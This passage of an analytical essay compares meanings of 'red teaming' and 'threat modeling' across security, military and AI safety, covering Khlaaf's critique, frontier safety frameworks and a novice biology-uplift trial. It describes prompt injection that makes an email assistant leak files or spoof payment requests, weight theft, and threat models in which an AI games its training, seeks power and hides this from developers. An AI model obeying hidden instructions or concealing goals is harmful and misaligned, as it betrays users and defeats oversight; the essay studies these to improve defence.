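The definitions are easier to compare using a specific test. Suppose a company pays a crowdworker to make its chatbot insult people. The company's security staff are not involved, and the worker does not attack an application in Stephens's sense. The worker is playing an adversary if they imitate the users who targeted Tay, but not really if they type whatever might produce a rude answer because the job pays by the conversation.

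In another test, a biologist asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily and judges whether the answers would help someone do it. The adversary is the person who would want that help, and they would be using the model rather than attacking it. If the model has no guardrails, the biologist is only finding out what information it can provide. If she has to get past guardrails, she is also testing how well they work.

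In an ordinary prompt injection against an email assistant, a tester's message gets the assistant to forward its owner's private correspondence to an outside address. The test has a clear adversary, but it is still a penetration test unless someone checks whether the company's defenders notice the messages leaving. The company could make it a red team exercise in Khlaaf's sense by not telling its security staff about the test and recording how long they take to respond.

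An automated run of 10,000 prompts corresponds to Matteo's scanner. Suppose none of the prompts produces a forbidden answer. If they were an independent random sample from a larger stock, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that stock is below about 0.03%. But an attacker can write a prompt outside any such stock. The result would be even weaker evidence if the prompts came from a public list that the developer had already used in training.

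Finally, a team tries to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The testers trick an employee into giving up a password, log in as that person and work their way to the server that holds the weights, while the security staff know nothing about the exercise. This is the same kind of test as the bank's, with the weights as the target. Theft of the weights is a serious risk for an AI company because the thief could run the model privately and remove the developer's controls.

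| Case | Tests an organisation's response (Khlaaf) | Has an adversary (Cattell) | Attacks an AI application's security (Stephens) | Structured search for flaws (2023 executive order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker provoking insults | No | Only if the worker plays a hostile user | No | Yes |
| Biologist checking for dangerous knowledge | No | Only if she plays a misuser | No | Yes |
| Tester making an email assistant leak messages | Only if someone measures the defenders' response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
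| Automated run of 10,000 prompts | No | Depends on the prompts | No | Yes |
| Team stealing weights through an employee's account | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since the route need not involve an AI feature | Yes, on a broad reading of "AI system" |

The executive order's definition covers all five tests, so the label would tell a reader very little about which one took place. Under Khlaaf's definition, only the theft of the weights qualifies without further conditions. Yet many people would not call that test "AI red teaming", even though it best fits the older meaning of red teaming. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) reported a usage that limits the term to prompting a model, which would exclude the theft test.

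### Whether red teaming needs a defender

Khlaaf starts from the security meaning of red teaming, but the military meaning was wider. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) identified three types of red team for the US Department of Defense: those that stand in for an adversary or competitor, those that play devil's advocate, and those that give senior managers independent judgment. Organisations use all three to challenge their own plans and assumptions.

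Some of the teams that stood in for an adversary did not imitate one closely. Since the early 1970s, a US Navy programme had looked for ways an enemy might find or threaten American missile submarines. It worked from physics and what was possible at sea, and did not try to imitate Soviet thinking. The Board considered it a successful red team and one of the longest established in the department.

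The UK Ministry of Defence moved even further from staged attacks. Its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to improve a decision or product. The handbook calls a group that takes on an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell" and says people often confuse it with a red team. By this terminology, the people who attacked the bank were a red cell. Usage varies within security too. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) notes that in security testing the "red team" can just be the testers, whereas in a cybersecurity exercise it fights a blue team.

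This history shows that red teaming has no single true meaning, but that only partly answers Khlaaf. She was writing about the meaning in cybersecurity, and the AI researchers who adopted the term in 2018 listed it among computer security practices, so they can't easily claim the British army's meaning afterwards. The wider military meaning also has requirements. The Defense Science Board wanted red teams to be independent, have support from the top, and report to people who would take their findings seriously. A crowdworker who collects insults doesn't challenge any of the company's plans. A biologist who tells management that a model is too dangerous to release comes closer to the military meaning, if management takes the warning seriously.

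*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes most red teaming of generative AI in four steps. The organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and use the results to reduce it. None of these steps examines the organisation that built the model. The report recommends that red teams examine the organisation too, because red teaming in other fields often reveals organisational gaps that can make a system fail. It also recommends learning from safety engineering.

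A better reply to Khlaaf is that some AI developers do have defenders. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, flag suspicious ones and close accounts. The staff who do this work much like the bank's analyst who saw a login at 3 a.m. A red team could test them by opening ordinary accounts and pursuing a forbidden goal for several weeks without warning the staff. If the company closed the accounts after two days, the exercise would have measured detection and response, so even misuse of a chatbot could meet Khlaaf's condition.

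But Perez and colleagues tested models rather than defenders of this kind, as did Ganguli and colleagues, and any repairs came afterwards. Guardrails aren't such defenders either, because they resemble the control that blocked the malicious program on the bank employee's laptop. Such a control may stop an attack, but that doesn't show how the staff would handle one that got through. OpenAI's GPT-Red did compete with defending models that adapted to its attacks during training, which is closer to a contest but still doesn't test people. There may also be no defender to test when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on a private machine, and as Sinha and colleagues point out, the developer can't fix vulnerabilities in copies it has already released.

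### What the name promises

Khlaaf's argument also depends on the term implying a certain rigour, which it does not reliably do in the security business. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) says that "red team" has become a catch-all. Some vendors use it to mean a penetration test, others a full simulation of an adversary, and others a relabelled assessment for regulatory compliance. SpecterOps sells red teaming and gains by distinguishing its product from cheaper ones, but Miessler makes a similar complaint. He blames sales and marketing people for using "red team" and "penetration test" almost interchangeably, and says that many companies' own security groups do the same.

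The word alone never guaranteed much, which weakens the claim that AI developers borrowed a fixed standard and failed to meet it. Their usage could still be harmful. SpecterOps says that security buyers now have difficulty knowing what they will get, which is close to the harm that Khlaaf predicted for AI. A bank can at least read its contract with the testers and ask for changes, but someone who learns from a product announcement that experts red-teamed a chatbot doesn't have that option.

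Developers can also answer that they define the term. Ganguli and colleagues explained how they used it, and the executive order contained a definition. Writers are free to stipulate a meaning, and readers who know the definition have no reason to assume that anyone broke into a server. But many more people see the term than see its definition. A headline that says a model was "red-teamed", for example, has no room to explain the word. OpenAI evidently didn't think that defining the term had removed the risk of misunderstanding, since it was still looking for clearer words.

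Stipulating a definition works better when the report also describes the test. If a developer writes that 50 specialists spent a month trying to get chemical weapons advice from a version without guardrails, it hardly matters whether the heading is "red teaming" or "expert evaluation". If the report says only that the model "underwent red teaming", readers have to guess the details, and those with a security background are likely to guess wrong.

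### Evidence that the name misled anyone

Khlaaf names no customer, official or company that drew a false conclusion from the term. CSET's 2023 article calls the usage misleading but gives no example either. Its strongest point is that regulators might require red teaming without defining it, which would leave developers to decide what to do. Feffer and colleagues raised the same doubt when they asked whether red teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". These are reasonable predictions about what a vague rule would allow, but they are not examples of someone relying on a test that never took place.

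There is better evidence that people are confused about the term. At DEF CON in 2024, CSET's researchers noticed that security people understood it differently from visitors to the AI Village, the conference's AI section. Stephens's poll on X was informal and reached whoever happened to see it. Both suggest that two people can use the term without noticing that they mean different things, but neither shows that anyone bought, approved or trusted an unsafe product as a result.

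Researchers could test Khlaaf's claim by giving two groups of software buyers the same description of a test, headed "red teaming" for one group and "boundary testing" for the other, and asking what attacks the product had withstood. If the first group more often assumed that someone had tried to break into the company's network, the name would be misleading them. Repeating the experiment without the description would show how much the description helps.

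Red teaming can also give false assurance when no one is confused by the name. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), which drew on interviews and on fieldwork that included DEF CON, concluded that red teaming works well for evaluating specific vulnerabilities but has substantial limits as a way to reduce real-world harm or judge the safety of a whole system. Those limits would remain if developers called the same work boundary testing. Red teams in security have the same limits, as the bank's test showed.

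The new name would help some readers much more than others. A bank's security manager who reads that a chatbot supplier has "red-teamed" its product may well assume that someone tried to break in through the supplier's staff and servers, and may skip a test the bank needs. The term "boundary-tested" would prevent that mistake. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child probably knows neither term, and could be too reassured by either.

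## What a threat model contains in security work

Khlaaf and other critics make a similar complaint about "threat modeling". In security, a threat model is a structured account of what someone is protecting, who might attack it, what the attackers can do, which routes they could take and which defences they would meet. The bank's managers were building one when they listed the functions whose failure would hurt most and chose a criminal gang for the testers to imitate. A red team needs a threat model before it starts because, as CSET points out in a survey of red teaming tools, the threat model determines which tests are allowed and which results count as harmful.

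Security teams also use threat models without any red team, ideally while the design is still easy to change. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, describes a methodical review of a system's design to find and correct security problems. The article explains that a flaw that would appear by chance once in a billion uses hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

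### The parts of a threat model

An asset is anything worth protecting, such as customer records or the ability to send mail in a director's name. An adversary starts with a goal, some knowledge of the system and some access to it. The right defences depend on all three. For example, a company needs different defences against a thief who can only send email than against a clerk who already has a password.

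A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that its designers trust from the parts they don't, and anything that crosses it needs checking. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element, since people trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their car.

A route of attack is the series of steps from the adversary's starting point to the asset, and a defence is anything that blocks, slows or reveals those steps. Any remaining risk is an accepted risk if someone has knowingly decided to leave it in place. Without a written record, nobody can later tell whether the company accepted a risk or overlooked it.

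Security people use some of this vocabulary loosely. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, but adds that some groups within security use the word for the attacker. Hernan and colleagues admit that the field has no well-established way to measure how good a threat model is, and say that anyone who claims to have the only right method is wrong.

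### Four questions and six kinds of threat

Adam Shostack worked on threat modeling at Microsoft and later wrote a textbook on it. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions and asks people not to reword them:

1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, often with a diagram of how data moves through it.
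2. "What can go wrong?" The team looks for threats. Shostack leaves the word "threat" out of the question because it starts arguments about definitions.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer.
4. "Did we do a good job?" The team checks whether it found threats, recorded them and fixed the problems, and whether the effort was worth repeating.

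None of the questions mentions an attacker. Shostack says they would work for crossing a busy street, where the danger is mostly careless drivers. The security content comes from the methods people use to answer the questions, especially the second.

The best known of these methods is STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat. Each one violates a property that a secure system should have:

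- Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else, which defeats authentication.
- Tampering means changing data or code without permission, which destroys its integrity.
- Repudiation means denying an action, as in "I didn't send that email", when nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure means showing data to someone who has no right to see it, which breaks confidentiality.
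- Denial of service means crashing or slowing a system so that its users can't rely on it being available.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining abilities that nobody authorised, as when an ordinary user becomes an administrator.

A team draws its diagram and then checks each part for the six STRIDE threats. A running program can face all six. Stored or moving data is mainly open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For the people and outside systems at the edges of the diagram, the concerns are spoofing and repudiation. Shostack recalls that Microsoft used to ask its teams simply to brainstorm, and found that they did much better with some structure.

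Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap, since someone who gains an administrator's powers can then tamper with data. Going through the list also doesn't prove that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when people combine systems that were each safe alone, for instance by connecting an office program to the internet.

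### An assistant that reads and sends company email

Connecting a language model to a mailbox creates this kind of problem. Suppose a company of 300 people gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the company's files, and writes and sends replies. CSET uses a similar system as an example, but these details are invented.

A short diagram answers Shostack's opening question. Outside mail arrives in a mailbox. The assistant reads the mailbox and the shared files, and passes finished messages to the mail server. The assets are the files, the mail and the right to send messages in an employee's name. The obvious trust boundary is between the internet and the mailbox, and the spam filter guards it. The other is inside the assistant, which gives the model a stranger's message and the employee's request together as text. Nothing at that point stops the model from treating the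 stranger's words as instructions.

Four adversaries cover much of what can go wrong:

| Adversary and goal | Knowledge and access | Route | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who wants the customer list | Can email any employee; knows roughly how such assistants work | Hidden instructions in a message make the assistant send the list out | An employee approves all mail to outside addresses |
| Fraudster who wants a payment | Can email any employee; knows the name of a supplier | Hidden instructions make the assistant tell the accounts department, in a manager's name, that the supplier has a new bank account | Accounts staff telephone the supplier on a number they already have |
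| Employee who wants to see colleagues' salaries | Has an ordinary account | Asks the assistant to search files that the employee cannot open | The assistant searches with that employee's permissions only |
| Vandal who wants to stop work | Can send mail in bulk | Thousands of long messages keep the assistant busy | A limit on how many messages the assistant reads from one sender |

These rows involve disclosure, spoofing, elevation of privilege and denial of service. The other two STRIDE categories, repudiation and tampering, cover problems that the table misses. An employee who sends an abusive message could blame the assistant, so the company needs a record of who approved what. The assistant could also damage files if it had permission to change them, but it doesn't need that permission.

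The most important design change stops the assistant from sending messages to outside addresses on its own, as the original plan allowed. It can now only draft them, and the employee must press a button to send them after seeing the recipient and the attachments. Hernan and colleagues list two old design principles that support the change: give each part of a system no more privileges than it needs, and never let a single condition permit an operation.

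As other defences, CSET suggests having its version of the assistant ignore malicious prompts in emails and report attackers to human support staff. Both depend on the assistant detecting an attack. The approval button can work even after the model has followed the hidden instructions, but it fails if the employee clicks without looking. It also means the assistant can no longer answer customers at night. The company still accepts the risk that a hidden instruction will spoil a summary or a draft.

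To check its work, the company could email itself a harmless hidden instruction and see whether the assistant sends any data outside the company. That test would not show whether the assistant might accidentally delete important files while doing what an employee asked. CSET makes much the same point about tools built for prompt injection, because other threat models involve different people and harms. Its other example of a threat model, a chatbot that gives ordinary users false legal advice, has no attacker and is closer to how AI safety researchers use the term.

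### Why a severity score is not a threat model

Security teams also score the weaknesses they find to decide what to fix first. DREAD, another Microsoft scheme, rates each weakness from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Organisations around the world use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a single score from 0 to 10.

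These schemes start from a weakness that someone has already identified. They don't describe the system, its trust boundaries or who might attack it. Khlaaf criticises proposals to rank the harms of AI systems with DREAD-like scores for this reason, saying that such scores rate vulnerabilities and do not model threats to a design. People in security also use the term "threat modeling" loosely. For example, an introduction to DREAD is titled *DREAD Threat Modeling*.

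It is also easy to read too much into the scores. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The database publishes only the base part of the score, which covers the weakness itself and leaves out an organisation's particular circumstances. If a supplier announces a vulnerability without giving details, the database lists it with the worst-case score of 10.

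*The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains a worse problem with DREAD. Different people give different scores, and nobody can say what separates a 6 from a 7. The discoverability score can also change overnight. Suppose the company rates the hidden-instruction weakness at 8 for damage, 6 for reproducibility, 9 for exploitability, 7 for affected users and 1 for discoverability. The average is 6.2, so a team that fixes everything above 6.5 leaves it unfixed. The next day someone describes the trick on a public mailing list. Discoverability rises to 10 and the average to 8, although the assistant hasn't changed.

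Microsoft ran into such conflicts repeatedly and replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", which sets in advance how serious each kind of bug is. Even a perfect score would only have measured how urgent the weakness was. Only the diagram showed that the assistant didn't need permission to send mail unsupervised.

### The attacker in machine learning research

Researchers in adversarial machine learning had their own version of the threat model years before ChatGPT. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err, and their threat models usually specified what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. The attacker might want one particular mistake, such as a cat labelled as a dog, or any mistake. In a "whitebox" attack the attacker knew everything about the model, while in a "blackbox" attack they could only send it inputs and see its outputs.

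What the attacker could change usually came down to a formula. He received an example $x$ with the correct label $y$, say a photograph of a stop sign, and could add a change $\delta$ whose size stayed below a limit $\epsilon$. He then looked for the change that most increased the model's error $L$:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The letter $p$ denotes the measure of size, such as the number of altered pixels. To find a good $\delta$, researchers typically computed gradients, which show how to alter the input so that the error rises fastest. Computing gradients normally requires access to the model's parameters. The researchers then reported how often the model got the altered examples wrong.

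In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that papers on defending against adversarial examples had mostly studied "abstract, toy games". The criticism came from inside the field, as most of the group worked at Google Brain and one member, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written the definition of adversarial examples that the paper used. They counted well over fifty papers with roughly the same rules, but knew of none that both applied those rules to securing a real system and did threat modeling for it.

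The best-known example, used in many papers, is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car must cope with a missing one anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues then looked for situations in which an attacker must make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling one. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose a message from scratch, as the thief in the email example would. Malware authors can rewrite a program however they like as long as it still works. The formula is also a poor measure of what people notice, because moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is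 a large change by most such measures but almost invisible to a person.

They acknowledged that their own scenarios were sketches, and failing to find a realistic case doesn't prove that none exists. They also exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, where the attackers were real. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed systems. So before the dispute over chatbots, machine learning researchers themselves had complained that AI researchers write threat models around implausible attackers.

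### What attackers do to deployed systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which it passed to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

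They also described how Facebook detects spam. A spammer has to get past several layers of checks, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to block anyone who sends a great many trial messages. The result is also delayed, so a spammer can't easily learn from each attempt. Researchers usually attack the model alone, which leaves out most of these defenses.

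Researchers had also neglected the money and effort that attacks require. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 attempts but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure effort by counting attempts, which leaves out the hours people spend. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

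The title claims more than the evidence supports. In their conference slides, the researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Incident databases might miss an attack that worked perfectly, because the victim might not notice it. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would exclude any that the detector confidently passed as harmless. Later work has sometimes overstated the attackers' success instead. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that the 9,000 pages "evaded" the detector, although the system had flagged them for experts to check.

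Later research mostly agrees that simple methods are the practical ones, but it offers few new observations of criminals at work. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases presented as real attacks, mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that monitor networks for intruders, because outsiders can't see or query the model. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that real cases are lacking.

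An attacker without gradients can still search for a way past a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would try random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. This is again an assumption about attackers, not a record of what they did. Gradients make the search more efficient, so removing them means the attacker needs more effort, but it doesn't make a weak detector safe.

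Most of this evidence concerns programs that classify things as harmful or harmless. Attacking an assistant that reads email is even easier, because the attacker can write instructions in ordinary English. The objection to gradient-based attacks also weakens when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone with a suitable computer can then calculate gradients and try the resulting attack on other products.

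## What AI safety calls a threat model, and the objection to it

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. *Threat Models (AI)*, Dougherty and Pfau's entry in the Alignment Forum wiki, defines it as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A security team draws up a threat model to protect a system from attackers, whereas a threat model in AI safety is meant to protect people, mostly outside the system, from harm the system helps cause.

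AI safety researchers use "threat model" for accounts of how future AI might escape human control. AI companies also use it for scenarios in which somebody misuses a model, for instance to make a weapon.

### Accounts of a future catastrophe

Rohin Shah of DeepMind set out the structure of a threat model as AI safety researchers use the term. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, he described it as combining a development model, which explains how people come to build very powerful AI, with a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argued that without a development model, researchers may solve problems that real systems won't have. He also thought nobody had yet produced a compelling example of either part.

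DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), a post by Kenton and colleagues on the company's safety team, sorts the best-known threat models by their technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. It names two technical causes:

- In specification gaming, the training itself rewards the wrong thing. If a system earns rewards for reports that look convincing, it may learn to invent data.
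- In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but competently pursues the wrong thing in new circumstances. A robot trained to clear rubbish in offices where all the rubbish was in black bags might go on to clear away people's luggage.

Catastrophe can happen when many AI systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off interact badly. It can also happen when a single system seeks power to achieve a goal its designers never intended. Five of the threat models the team reviewed combined both technical causes with power-seeking. The team found no published threat model in which goal misgeneralisation led to disaster through the interaction of many systems, and suggested that someone write one.

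The team then asked which threat model was most likely to be right if misaligned AI did cause a catastrophe. In their answer, developers scale up existing methods and train a system on human feedback. The system comes to plan towards a goal nobody intended, seeks power and hides this from its developers, and the people in charge fail to understand the warning signs. The team stressed that this answer did not depend on how probable such a catastrophe was. A reviewer later still endorsed the classification but was unsure how likely the deception was to arise in language models.

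These accounts help researchers decide what to work on, which is also one use of a threat model in security. But a security team can check its diagram against a system that exists or that someone is designing. *Threat Model Literature Review*, the detailed companion to the DeepMind post, praises one influential argument because it splits into separate claims, which lets readers estimate a probability for each and see where they disagree. It also notes that the argument lacks a development model, an explanation of how anyone would come to build the dangerous system.

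### Misuse scenarios in company frameworks

Companies put their threat models into frontier safety policies, which set out how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns a threat model to each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each threat model identifies risks of severe harm and sets a threshold of ability at which a model would meaningfully increase them. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for this treatment, a risk must meet five conditions:

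1. Someone can describe a plausible causal path from the AI to the harm.
2. Tests can measure the abilities that the path depends on.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. The harm would be new, in the sense that the same people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly reverse it.

OpenAI's "High" biological threshold shows how a scenario becomes a rule. In the scenario, a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, carries out an attack with a known biological or chemical agent. A model reaches the threshold if it gives the novice meaningful help in creating such an agent, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert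 develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole production process without human intervention. OpenAI's rule is then to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar method. Google analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The framework defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's critical abilities to cause harm, whether Google has released the model or someone has stolen it. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

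The choice of scenarios determines which harms get this treatment. Google has a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and deals with it through product rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A security engineer could say the same of any threat model, but requiring harms to be measurable makes it easier to leave out those that nobody yet knows how to test for.

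### A biological scenario and its links

Reduced to its links, a biological misuse scenario looks something like this:

1. A person or small group decides to cause mass casualties with a disease.
2. They find out what this would take and make a plan.
3. They obtain materials and a place to work.
4. They succeed at the laboratory work.
5. They release the result before the police find them.
6. Public health authorities fail to contain the outbreak.

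If $p_1$ is the chance that the scenario gets past its opening link, and each later $p_i$ is the chance of getting past the next link after reaching it, the chance of the whole scenario is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6$$

A model that doubles any one of these chances doubles $P$, provided the others don't change. If the laboratory work succeeds in 4% of attempts instead of 2%, the expected number of disasters doubles. But if checks by suppliers make it almost impossible to obtain materials, $P$ stays close to zero even after doubling. A developer therefore needs to know how much the model helps at each link and how strong the other barriers are. Most biology benchmarks test written knowledge, so their results are better evidence of how much a model helps with planning than of whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

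In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory link directly. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day, with no instruction except on safety and on using language models. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

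The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants made a virus that researchers use to carry genes, a type not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

That result leaves open whether the models made a difference, because so few people finished. The true effect could lie anywhere from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

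The partial results favoured the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

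The models were least useful where the task required exact choices. For DNA assembly, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

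The trial bears only partly on OpenAI's threshold. Like the threshold, it compared the models with ordinary internet tools, and it used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But some participants knew less than OpenAI's "novice", since nearly a fifth came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and people have had another year to learn how to use them.

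### Khlaaf's case for hazard analysis

None of the participants attacked a language model. The trial measured how much a model could help someone do something dangerous in the world, and Khlaaf argues that threat modeling is the wrong method for finding and assessing harms of that kind. Threat modeling protects a system from its surroundings. If the worry is what the system may do to its surroundings, she writes, safety engineering already has frameworks for it, built around three terms that writers on AI tend to use interchangeably:

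- A hazard is a condition that can result in a system harming life, health, property or the environment.
- A risk is an assessment of a hazard by how probable it is and how severe the result would be.
- A threat belongs to security, where an undesirable event can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

By these definitions, a language model that gives usable advice on weapons presents a hazard even if nobody has broken into anything. The risk depends on how often people would use the advice and how many deaths would result.

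Khlaaf doesn't want developers to give up threat modeling. A threat can be a type of hazard, so a hazard analysis can contain threat models wherever an attacker could make the system cause harm. For the infusion pump, the hazard is a wrong dose, and developers need a threat model only for the outsider who might cause it.

Khlaaf's method starts with the conditions in which a system is meant to work, which engineers of self-driving cars call its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in snow. For AI, she would have assessors record the application, the people involved, the parts of the system, the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and the assets. They would then look for hazards in how these combine, score each hazard by severity and frequency, and keep adding safeguards until no undesirable risk remains.

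One of her examples is a program that classifies images of skin. Its training data contain too few images of darker skin, so it may label a patient's cancer harmless. She scores this hazard 2B, meaning that the harm is critical and probable. The hazard involves no attacker, so an analyst who began by listing adversaries could easily miss it.

Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment. She argues that whether a system does what its designers intended is a question about requirements, and that safety engineers also ask what harm it could do while meeting those requirements. DeepMind's threat models are about systems whose goals differ from their designers' intentions, so they would not cover a surveillance system that works as intended and ruins innocent people's lives. DeepMind's team deliberately covered only technical causes and set aside bad human decisions about how to use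 AI, but a reader who took its review for a survey of AI's dangers would miss cases like the surveillance system.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Two years later, Khlaaf extended the argument with a colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that permit more risk. They are mainly concerned with military uses, where a weak standard may lead to deaths.

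Their model is nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued that experts should estimate a technology's risks and society should decide which ones to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already tolerate. Safety engineers now set numerical targets for equipment too. For example, a protective system in the strictest class may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

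Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the companies' frameworks. The companies promise, for instance, that models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't say what counts as one or how improbable it has to be. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by defining severe harm in deaths and dollars, but its thresholds describe what a model can do and don't set an acceptable yearly probability of thousands of deaths. Google's framework allows the company to judge a risk acceptable partly because other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. That may be a fair estimate of the danger one more model adds, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest.

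The charge that the new vocabulary serves to speed up adoption is less convincing, because OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting development in some circumstances, which would slow adoption. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote Vice President Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" as a sign that AI researchers had stripped the word "safety" of its engineering meaning, but a politician could have dismissed safety in either sense. Their stronger point is that no public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so companies have decided for themselves. They admit that such a decision can take years or decades.

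They also deny that anyone can assess the "general" safety of a model. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. A model that writes a polite request for payment has no way to distinguish a supplier from a fraudster, so whether the text does harm depends on facts outside the model.

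The misuse scenarios partly meet this objection, because they specify who is using the model, what for, and what else that person could have used. But the threshold then describes only the model. The trial shows how much detail this can leave out, since the same models seemed to help beginners grow cells but often misled them about DNA. An expert would probably have caught more of the mistakes.

### What defenders of the term can reply

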